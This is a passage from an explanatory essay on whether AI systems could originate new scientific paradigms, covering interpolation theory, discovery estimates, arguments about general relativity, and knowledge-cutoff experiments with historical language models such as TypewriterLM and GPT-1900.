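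All of these concepts belong to known physics. Krenn and colleagues write that their approach needs an enormous search space, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. A simulator contains only the physics people put into it, so the search cannot discover a new law. But a detector, once built, could detect phenomena that the simulator did not include. Adhikari said that he would most like to find "the wild new astrophysical thing no one has imagined". If a machine-designed detector picked up such a signal, the machine would have helped to start a revolution as Jansky's antenna did, though somebody would still have to explain the signal.

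### Whether better prediction entrenches old concepts

Djajadikerta warns that AI may lead to "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving inside current frameworks while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of question. He gives the example of William Farr, who found that cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London fell with height above the Thames. Farr blamed bad air, but low-lying districts had more deaths because they were closer to contaminated water. An AI trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak well, but it could not have derived a waterborne microbe from them, because nobody had recorded one. Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* similarly complains that AI is exceptionally good at doing more of what scientists already do.

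The argument is strong against a system that can only fit existing records. But in Djajadikerta's own account, Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch escaped the old framework with microscopes and culture dishes. An AI system that designs instruments, or decides what to measure next, can add variables that the old records lack. A new idea can also add a variable without a new instrument. The physician John Snow could have traced the water supply of cholera victims with Farr's tools, but he first had to suspect the water. In 1854 he found out which company supplied the houses where people had died. Customers of a company that drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames suffered 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, compared with 37 for a company with a cleaner source upstream.

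Accurate prediction can also expose the failures of a framework. Astronomers noticed the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century, only because Newton's theory predicted the rest so well. The shift stood out because Newton's theory could not be adjusted to fit it, whereas a neural network might simply learn it. Djajadikerta describes a model, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, that predicted orbits accurately from a patchwork of regularities and had no representation of gravity. Given enough data on Mercury, such a model could add the extra shift to its patchwork, and nobody would see an anomaly unless they also compared the data with an explicit theory.

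## Theoretical arguments about whether models can go beyond their training data

People who doubt that AI can originate a paradigm often say that a model only interpolates, meaning that it fills gaps between its training examples. If so, a model trained on the physics of 1904 could add to that physics but never replace it. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a gap, and the most precise definition comes from geometry.

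### Interpolation in geometry

A training example can be represented as a point whose coordinates are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The *convex hull* of the points *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ is the set of all their weighted averages *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls it interpolation when a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation when it falls outside.

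When data has many coordinates, nearly every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training data, because it only has to be more extreme than the training data in one coordinate. Suppose 1,000 training points and one new point each have 1,000 independent coordinates, all drawn the same way. In any one coordinate, the new point has 2 chances in 1,001 of being the highest or the lowest. The chance that it is neither in any coordinate is (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, and even then it may lie outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains the same effect by noting that most of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies near its boundary. If the radius of a 100-dimensional ball shrinks by 5%, the ball keeps only 0.6% of its volume.

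Balestriero and his co-authors cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the training points if there are fewer than √(2ᵈ)/*d* of them. For *d* = 100 this is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion. Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so the researchers also tested ImageNet pictures, using a trained network to represent each one as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, but with 30 numbers only 1% did. If interpolating means staying inside the hull, the claim that models only interpolate is false, because a network that correctly labels new photographs is nearly always working outside it.

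Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull was being measured in the wrong coordinates. For example, if two artificial neurons respond to the angle of a line, their responses trace a curve as the angle changes. If the training data contain only the two ends of the curve, their hull is the straight line between those ends. The curve bends away from that line, so every angle in between falls outside the hull. He compressed the 128 numbers inside some small image classifiers to eight or fewer with almost no loss of accuracy, and most test images then fell inside the hull. Distance from the training examples also predicted accuracy better than whether an image fell inside the hull.

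The same network can therefore interpolate under one description of the data and extrapolate under another, and neither result shows whether it has produced a new concept. Chemists knew that benzene's formula was C₆H₆ before Kekulé proposed the ring. On a chart whose axes are the numbers of carbon and hydrogen atoms, a ring and a chain with that formula are the same point, so the chart would not show any change from an idea that transformed chemistry. A new photograph of a cat lies outside the convex hull of all earlier photographs, even though it requires no new concept.

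### Missing mass and discovery

Statisticians can estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. They call this probability the *missing mass*, and the Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds of item seen exactly once divided by the size of the sample. If a birdwatcher has seen ten birds (four sparrows, three robins, a wren, a finch and an owl), three species have appeared once, so the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 3/10. The reasoning is that if one of the ten birds is removed at random, there is a 3/10 chance that its species is missing from the remaining nine.

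Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this estimate in 2024 to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, assigns unseen statements a total probability close to the estimate. Most unseen statements are false, so if the model cannot distinguish the true ones, it must produce falsehoods at about that rate.

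*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to discoveries, which are also unseen statements. The paper assumes that there is a frontier of plausible statements, each with a chance between *α* and *β* of being true, and that nearly everything beyond it is false. Let *μ* be the share of training statements that occur only once, and *ρ* the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. For a well-calibrated model and a large training set, the expected share of discoveries in the model's output lies between *α*(1 − *ρ*)*μ* and *βμ*. If *μ* is 20%, *α* and *β* are both 10%, and *ρ* is 50%, the expected share is between 1% and 2%, with nine falsehoods on the frontier for every discovery.

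They tested the theory on two open models, from OpenAI and Google, with knowledge cutoffs in mid-2024. In one task, the model had to name a material's exact formula, given a set of chemical elements, the properties the material should have and a description of its crystal structure with the composition hidden. The test formulas first appeared in a public database between November 2024 and September 2025. In the other task, the model had to find the single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a given level of activity in three types of cell.

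The researchers trained each model further on data in which between 0% and 100% of examples were one of a kind. A material counted as one of a kind if its combination of elements occurred only once. In both tasks, success rose with the share of these examples. OpenAI's model found the right material within 16 attempts in 21.3% of cases at the lowest share and 27.8% at the highest. The rise persisted when every training set had 10,000 examples from 5,000 combinations, so more varied data doesn't fully explain it. It disappeared when the researchers repeated the data three or five times, which made the models less well calibrated. In a separate test on materials from the same period as the training data, false answers increased along with discoveries.

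The effect is real but modest, since the model succeeded in 21.3% of cases even when no combination was unique. Most of its ability must have come from something else, perhaps its original training. The measure is strict because it rejects every valid material except the recorded one. The task is narrow because the elements are given and the model must supply only their proportions. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can verify that a model's finding is novel if the model's training data are closed. The dates in this experiment reduce that problem, though a formula could have appeared in a paper before it reached the database.

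The theory takes the set of possible statements as fixed, which is a larger difficulty for the question of paradigms. The set could include every sentence of up to 100 words, which would cover the principles of relativity. But then someone would have to estimate how likely each sentence was to be true given the physics of 1904, and Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that *α* and *β* are hard to estimate even for their own tasks.

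### The proposed "novelty horizon"

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, claim that language models cannot produce valid scientific data for tasks beyond a certain boundary. A task is beyond this boundary if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain, or information more recent than the training data.

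To test this, they asked a model to write a program that would generate measurements from a short circuit containing diodes, and compared the output with real measurements. In the real data, voltage, current and resistance deviated from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy. In the generated data, they agreed to within 10⁻¹⁶ ohms, a sign that the program had calculated one quantity from the others. When the researchers gave the model the full experimental procedure, the generated voltages stayed below 0.3 volts and missed the range in which the diodes matter.

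The experiment is a good warning against using invented data, but it does not establish a limit on discovery, because a physicist could not have written down that sensor's noise without measuring it either. The three conditions also differ greatly in strength. Balestriero and colleagues found that almost every new image is outside the hull, yet networks label new images correctly, so the first condition cannot identify where models fail. The second is close to circular unless someone can say in advance which reasoning the correlations contain. The third is true of a model that works only from memory, but a model with tools can search for newer information or run the circuit and read the meter.

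Training with verifiable rewards weakens the second condition further. Suppose a proof needs five steps, and a model trained on human text would choose each one with probability 1/100. It would write the whole proof about once in 10 billion attempts. If practice on easier problems, graded by a proof checker, raises each probability to 1/10, the model needs about 100,000 attempts. Search and training together can therefore reach a proof that was practically absent from the distribution the model learned to imitate. Game-playing programs can learn without any human examples by playing against themselves.

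This method is limited because it needs both a checker and easier problems on which the model sometimes succeeds. If a step has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and no easier problem makes it more likely, no realistic search will find it. Some evidence also suggests that the training transfers poorly to forming hypotheses. Sun and Saparov (2025) built artificial worlds in which models had to find the simplest explanation of some observations. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the models did well in simple worlds and much worse in complex ones, even after training with verifiable rewards.

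### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues built the accurate orbit predictor that Djajadikerta described. They tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

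Because the model output only positions, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples labelled with the force on a planet. A model that already relied on Newton's law should have learned to predict forces quickly, but this one predicted them poorly. A program that searched for a formula to match these predictions produced results that looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

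The experiment shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct concept. But predicting a planet's next position does not require a law of force. Johannes Kepler did it with ellipses decades before Newton. The training also did not favour one short law over many local rules. Other programs favour short formulas and have recovered equations and conservation laws from data, though people choose the variables and operations for them. A language model could also propose laws in writing and test each on the orbits, which is closer to what Newton did than adjusting weights to fit positions.

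### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, the 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. He concludes that it could not, because he rules out two kinds of inference as routes to the theory and argues that models lack what the third requires.

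Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when a physicist calculates an orbit from Newton's law. Zahavy thinks a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. But deduction begins with axioms, so it cannot supply new ones. He also concedes that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light, and could discard mistaken assumptions by trying different subsets. These concessions weaken his case, because a system can learn from a contradiction that some axiom must be dropped, even when every measurement agrees with the old theory. That gives the system a reason to look for a replacement, though it still has to find one.

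A model that learns by induction infers rules from many cases and revises them when its predictions are wrong. Zahavy argues that Newton's theory of gravity left such a model almost no errors to correct. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they named Vulcan. Schmidhuber has proposed that discovery means compressing observations into shorter descriptions. Zahavy replies that Einstein's route made physics more complicated before making it simpler, so a system that looked only for compression might have chosen the Vulcan explanation.

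He is right that no crisis in the data forced physicists to replace Newton's theory. But data did help Einstein choose among his own attempts. By the summer of 1915 he knew that his draft theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and that November he was thrilled when his new equations gave the right one.

The remaining kind of inference is abduction, which proposes a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, such as when a doctor chooses the most likely disease from a known list. He doesn't think they can do "manipulative" abduction, in which someone invents a new cause by acting on an imagined situation.

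His example is Einstein's equivalence principle. In Newton's theory, gravity pulls on a body in proportion to its gravitational mass *m*ᵍ, and the body resists acceleration in proportion to its inertial mass *m*ⁱ. A falling body therefore accelerates at *g* × *m*ᵍ/*m*ⁱ. All bodies fall alike only if the two masses are equal. Experiments had confirmed that they are equal to about one part in a billion, but nobody knew why. Einstein imagined a physicist in a lift that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, whatever they are made of. Einstein concluded that being in the lift and being in a gravitational field are physically equivalent, at least within a small region.

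Zahavy holds that Einstein reached the equivalence principle by simulating bodily sensations, which a language model has never had. He proposes training AI in interactive simulated worlds where it could carry out the equivalent of Einstein's falling-lift thought experiment. However, the principle also explained a known and peculiar fact, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. A system without bodily experience would have ranked this fact near the top if it had listed precise coincidences that existing theories allow but do not explain.

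### Whether abduction needs a body

Einstein said that words played little part in his thinking, which shows at most how one person made the discovery. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Zahavy some support. It argues that people's mental simulations inherit constraints from physical experience, while models simulate in symbols and so make mistakes about physical causes. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) treats as an open question whether language models have, or could learn, internal circuits for such simulation. If models could learn these circuits from text, the lack of a body would not be decisive.

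In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) argues that abduction needs a representation that makes the relevant structure visible, and that a body is only one way to get it. He documents a case in which a model looked at a diagram from the theory of gravitational waves, proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. Farmer acknowledges that one episode cannot establish a general ability. It can refute the claim that every abduction requires a body, if recognising an equivalence counts as abduction. The equivalence principle might count too, since it equates two things that physicists had treated as separate.

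In another reply, Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and the quantum theory of a massless particle. Einstein's route was therefore not the only one. But Feynman already knew the equations, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, so his derivation does not show that someone could have reached general relativity that way at the time.

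Balani and Panda accept that models cannot make the jump to new axioms but explain it differently. Their example is Planck's introduction of energy quanta. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy. They argue that Planck gave up a classical assumption because this error was intolerable, and that bodily sensation played no part. They conclude that a system can invent a new axiom only if its errors carry a physical penalty that grows with their size, whereas a language model with fixed weights uses no more energy when it is wrong than when it is right.

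Planck is a good counterexample to the claim that originating a paradigm requires a body, but his case is poor evidence that it requires errors to have consequences. Balani and Panda write that he had no dataset to compress, yet they also say that his formula already fitted the available measurements. Many historians doubt that the infinity motivated him. The evidence from models is also indirect. Balani and Panda cite a test in which one model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while the spread of its probabilities over possible next words barely changed. This suggests that the model did not register its own uncertainty. That is a serious weakness in a researcher, but it does not show that the remedy must involve energy. Errors already have consequences in training with verifiable rewards.

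These replies disagree partly because they count different achievements as the jump. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) mentions an argument by Gangloff that the jump is not a single capacity and that benchmarks should test its mechanisms separately. For example, a model could be good at noticing a contradiction and dropping an assumption but bad at inventing a replacement.

### Theory before data

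*Theory Is All You Need* (2024), by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, makes a related argument that does not rely on the body. It contends that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can form a theory that the data do not yet support and then look for evidence. One of its examples is powered flight. Around 1900, most recorded attempts had failed, and eminent scientists, including Lord Kelvin, doubted that heavier-than-air machines would fly. A system that matched its beliefs to the published evidence would have doubted it too. The Wright brothers believed such machines could fly, divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each.

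The argument is right that imitating text does not reward beliefs that go beyond the evidence, but such beliefs are easy to produce. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that another planet existed, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which did not exist. Both times he had a theory before he had the data to confirm it, so what mattered was the search that followed. A language model can already be instructed to assume that an unpopular theory is true and to design experiments for it. It remains uncertain whether the model would choose a theory worth the expense of testing.

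People also learn from finite data. Einstein had read a limited number of books and lived for 28 years when he thought of the equivalence principle, so finite training data alone cannot rule out new paradigms. Anyone arguing that AI cannot originate them has to name another difference between AI and people, such as a body, the ability to run experiments or the persistence to pursue one idea for eight years. Developers can try to add each of these. To test Zahavy's version of the argument, they could give two identical models only the physics known before 1907 and let one of them also act in a simulated world. If Zahavy is right, only the model that can act could propose the equivalence principle.

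## Tests on models that know nothing after a historical date

In a knowledge-cutoff test, researchers train a model only on material from before a chosen date and ask it to make a discovery that came later. They can try this with relativity because much of what physicists had in print before it now exists in digital form.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for such a test. In a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, he suggested "training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He called this a true test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. He thought today's systems clearly could not pass and that AGI was still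 a few years away. In Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, he is more tentative, calling it "one way we maybe would test" for AGI. In a variant, the cutoff is just before 1905, and the model is given the puzzling measurements of the time and asked to come up with special relativity.

One objection to using the test for AGI is that almost no human could pass it. Einstein needed eight years and a mathematician's help, so a system that failed could still match nearly every working physicist, and one that passed would have more than ordinary human ability. Hassabis can reply that his definition of AGI covers everything human brains have achieved, including Einstein's work. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying that a system that passed "would be AGI", yet in the Indian conversation he complained that current systems win olympiad medals and still fail at simple maths. A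 system that derived general relativity could have similar gaps, so passing would not be enough to meet his definition. The test is better suited to the narrower question of whether a machine can originate a paradigm.

### Building a model of the past

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe building TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. They collected English text from 1700 onwards, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries, and ended up with 54 billion tokens, whereas developers of modern models use trillions. The only collection of scientific papers, from the Royal Society, makes up 0.13% of the text, though the Harvard books also include works on science.

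Software has to convert images of old pages into text, and this optical character recognition (OCR) makes many mistakes. In a sample from *Pre-1900 Corpus*, the training text for another historical model, "Cossack" appears as "Oossack". *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) found that, for the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary OCR text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

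Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with high OCR scores, rejoined words split at line breaks, and deleted library stamps and web addresses. They also built a new tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so that the model would not inherit a modern vocabulary. They trained the model on about two and a half passes through the corpus.

At this stage a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually fix this by training it on example answers from people or other models, but those answers would bring in modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if all its words came from an old source passage or from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". A modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the first 1,000 questions for these answers, and people checked the questions for leaks of modern knowledge. The researchers then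 trained TypewriterLM on those examples to write questions for a larger set of 287,860 answers.

### How later knowledge gets in

Text from after the cutoff date often gets into the training data because it is misdated. A library may date every volume of a journal by the first, so a volume from 1920 is listed under 1882. TypewriterLM could output the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Later text may also get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

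To check models for knowledge from after their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how poorly a model predicted the text describing each event, using the same logarithmic penalty as in training, expressed in bits per byte of text. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. A working cutoff should produce such a rise, but a few leaked facts would hardly change the average.

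They then asked the models directly whether they knew about each event and when it happened. They excluded descriptions that contained a year and events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could not date and explain, which left 1,744 questions. Gemini also graded the answers. Strict grading required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while relaxed grading required only the detail. The table gives results for the three strongest historical models, in versions trained to answer questions.

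| Model | Weights | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The low figures in the last column can understate leakage, because a model that recalls few old events would also fail to recall most leaked ones. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 20.3% of the earlier events and 0.6% of the later ones. If it recalls leaked events as well as it recalls earlier ones, about 3% of the later events are in its training text. This estimate is rough, because leaked events probably appear less often than others, which would make the true share higher, and some apparent leaks may be lucky guesses, which would make it lower. A few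 misdated textbook pages might be enough to reveal relativity to a capable model, so researchers would also have to search the corpus for text about relativity.

### Two attempts

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the more direct attempt in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained his model, GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of old text and then on physics books of the period. He then used reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training on graded answers). According to his model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the prompts present evidence such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies or radioactive decay, and the model must work out why nineteenth-century physics cannot explain it. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

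GPT-1900 once inferred from experiments on light that light must consist of disconnected pieces, an idea similar to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. But it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

It is hard to know how much the model itself contributed to its better answers. The task reveals that the model's physics has failed. Luo and colleagues point out that Hla used text that modern language models had written freely to teach GPT-1900 to answer questions. In another model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla acknowledges that the standard version's training data include some material from after 1900, and describes a cleaner replacement.

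Reinforcement learning can also give the model knowledge from after the cutoff date, because any grader today knows which answers turned out to be right. Even a grader who only marks answers good or bad can convey up to one bit per mark, so ten marks could in principle single out one hypothesis among about a thousand. Version 6 took 385 training steps to reach its best score.

For special relativity, Hla's *GPT-1905* is a better starting point. It is the same size but was trained on about 40 billion tokens of pre-1905 text. According to its model card, its knowledge includes Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity or the photon.

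Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, Talkie-1930, on 260 billion tokens. Its training data runs to the end of 1930, after both theories of relativity were published, so it cannot be used for Hassabis's test. They suggest asking such models for later inventions instead, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 or Turing's imaginary machine of 1936. Turing's machine would make a good target because graders could check separately whether the model proves his theorem and whether it finds a convincing definition of a mechanical procedure.

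Tests so far have measured whether models trained on old text can learn Python from a few examples in the prompt. Each model got 100 tries per problem, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie, a model trained on text up to 1930, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This goes beyond copying, since Python did not exist in 1930, but it is very far from originating a new concept.

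Levine and colleagues found that Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. This contradicts their description of such models as "contamination-free by construction".

### Why modern models cannot take the same test

An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that giving a modern model the evidence of 1904 and telling it to ignore everything later would not work, although it would be much cheaper than training a model without later knowledge. The experiment concerns *reinterpretation*, which means replacing a theory with one that makes the same predictions but has less structure, as Einstein did when he dropped the ether from Lorentz's theory.

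The researchers showed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b pairs of rival theories and asked which theory in each pair was the reinterpretation. They used three episodes from history and two they constructed. In the "named" condition, the theories kept their usual terms. In the "blind" condition, every term had a meaningless new name, but the model still saw statistics on how well each theory fitted the data. The "bare" condition also left out the statistics. They ran each episode 12 times per condition, for 60 trials per condition, and guessing would be right half the time.

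| Episode | Named | Blind | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant supernovae look faint because of dark energy, or because of grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity, or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals, or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model seems to be "recalling rather than judging". But its score fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed from the constructed episodes, whose history it cannot have read. Meaningful names may simply make a problem easier to understand. Sixty trials on five episodes also provide much less information than trials on sixty episodes would.

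The blind score for relativity stayed at 100% because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Without that episode, the overall blind score drops to 17 out of 48, or 35%. A modern model that derives special relativity from the evidence of 1904 may therefore be reproducing the theory from its training data, even when the terms are renamed. Tests of current models need discoveries made after the training data ends, as in Uzunoglu and colleagues' work on materials, or artificial worlds whose laws are in no textbook.

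### How close others came to relativity

Before anyone can say whether a model has rediscovered relativity, they have to decide what counts. In 1904 Lorentz published equations that relate positions and times in the ether to those in a laboratory moving through it at speed *v*. In modern notation they are

*x*′ = *γ*(*x* − *vt*) and *t*′ = *γ*(*t* − *vx*/*c*²), with *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Special relativity uses the same equations.

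Suppose two lamps flash at *t* = 0, one at *x* = 0 and the other one light-second away. If *v* is 0.6*c*, then *γ* is 1.25, so *t*′ is 0 for the first flash and 1.25 × (−0.6) = −0.75 seconds for the second. Lorentz called *t*′ "local time" and treated it as a mathematical aid, while *t* remained the true time. Einstein took *t*′ to be the time on the moving observer's clocks, and as true as *t*. The flashes are therefore not simultaneous for that observer.

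Poincaré came even closer. By 1900 he had interpreted local time as the time shown by moving clocks synchronised with light signals, and in 1904 he stated a principle of relativity. In June 1905, the month Einstein submitted his paper, Poincaré corrected an error in Lorentz's theory and showed that the transformations form a group, which means, among other things, that applying two in a row is equivalent to applying a third. But he kept the ether and the distinction between true and apparent time. A grader who compared formulas would have to pass Poincaré, even though he would probably fail a test for the new concept of time.

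Programs can look for surplus structure like the ether. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a method that calculates how much each prediction changes when a theory's parameters change. If some change in the parameters affects no prediction, the theory may contain something it does not need. In Lorentz's theory, changing the laboratory's speed through the ether had no effect that instruments of the time could measure. On an artificial physical system, the method found five such changes, but only one reflected a real redundancy. The other four reflected symmetries, and removing them would have destroyed conserved quantities, so the researchers needed a second test to distinguish redundancies from symmetries. They also surveyed 14 automated discovery systems and found none that replaces a theory that already fits the data with a simpler one that fits equally well.

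General relativity also had a near co-discoverer. Einstein lectured on his unfinished theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and the mathematician David Hilbert began to work on it. Hilbert submitted a paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. Historians disagree about what that paper contained, because the surviving printer's proofs do not show the equations in their final explicit form and part of a sheet is missing. Either way, Hilbert started from Einstein's framework, so the episode suggests that someone else could have found the equations but is not evidence that anyone else would have thought of the framework.

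This affects the choice of 1911 as a cutoff. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in June 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry in 1908, and the mathematics of curved spaces was older. A model trained on all this work would already have the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model could not reach. It would still have to conclude that gravity is the curvature of space and time, as Einstein did around 1912, and then find the equations. However, most of this work was in German, and TypewriterLM and Talkie were trained almost entirely on English text. The problem could therefore be hard or nearly hopeless, depending on which languages the corpus covers.

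### What a pass or a failure would mean

A model might pass partly because of hints in the prompt. Suppose physicists in 1911 had 50 open problems, and a prompt mentions three: Mercury's orbit, the equality of gravitational and inertial mass, and the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity. The model is then given one of 19,600 possible sets of three, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that these problems belonged together. Requesting a new theory of gravity would also rule out the explanation of Mercury's orbit that many astronomers then preferred, a cloud of faint matter around the Sun.

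Selection effects in the corpus can provide a similar hint. In a Hacker News discussion, the writer Gwern warns that some old texts may have survived and been digitized only because later physics proved them right. A library that reprinted Lorentz and discarded his rivals' work would make his approach look more promising than it did in 1904.

If one of today's historical models failed to find relativity, that would show very little about whether language models in general could, because these models have trouble even with school science. Luo and colleagues gave several of them multiple-choice science questions on which guessing gets about 25%. On the easier set, GPT-1900 scored 36.7%, TypewriterLM 43.3% and Talkie 55.8%, all in versions without question-answering training. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%. On the harder set, GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, no better than guessing. Modern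 wording may explain some of the gap. When the researchers rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and the modern models' scores fell.

Larger models would help, but the supply of old text limits their useful size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The strongest current systems are far more capable, so that model's failure would still not show that AI cannot originate a paradigm. A model that only reads may also lack scientific taste. In the conversation that IISc transcribed, Hassabis said that machines would need active experimentation to develop it, but he did not say whether the model in his test could do experiments.

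Finding evidence for a limit in principle would require testing a series of models of increasing size. If larger models kept getting better at the ordinary physics of the period but came no closer to relativity, small size would become a less plausible explanation for the failure.

### A fair test

Researchers should first test whether the model can do normal science. They could remove some routine results of the 1890s from the training text and ask the model to find them. If it cannot, there is no point in asking it to find relativity. To make the model more capable despite the limited text, they could train it with verifiable rewards on algebra and calculus problems from nineteenth-century examination papers. A program can check the answers without using modern physics.

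Researchers could check for leakage by asking about facts that nobody could have deduced before the cutoff date, such as the name astronomers gave Pluto in 1930. A model that repeatedly answers such questions correctly was trained on later text. Researchers could also train copies of the model with one, ten or a hundred pages about relativity added to the training data. If the supposedly clean model answers like the copy trained on ten pages, leakage is the likely explanation.

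The prompt should use problems that physicists identified at the time. In 1900 Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics: the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and a puzzle about how energy divides among the motions of molecules. Poincaré surveyed further difficulties in a 1904 lecture. The prompt should include all of these, even those unrelated to relativity, and let the model choose which to work on.

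Graders should write down in advance whether Poincaré's version of relativity would count. They could then mix the model's proposal with ones that physicists made, rewrite them all in the same style, and have specialists rank them without knowing which one is the model's. The model should submit only one theory, because if it submitted 10,000 and one was relativity, the graders, not the model, would have picked it out. It should also submit a prediction that distinguishes its theory from rival theories.

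The researchers should also repeat the test with several cutoffs. A model that derived special relativity from the literature up to 1904 would have taken one step beyond Lorentz and Poincaré. If it could do so from the literature up to 1890, when Michelson and Morley's result was known but Lorentz had not yet introduced local time, it would have worked out most of the steps itself.

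## Analogy between distant fields

GPT-1900, the model trained on nineteenth-century text, explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. These comparisons did not help, but scientists often credit new theories to equally remote ones, such as the comparison between an atom and the solar system. If new frameworks often come from distant fields, language models might be good at finding them, because their training text covers more subjects than any person has read about. Using an analogy requires retrieving a useful source, mapping it onto the problem, and judging whether the result is worth pursuing. Experiments on models have mostly tested mapping, but people struggle most with retrieval.

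### Mapping the solar system onto the atom

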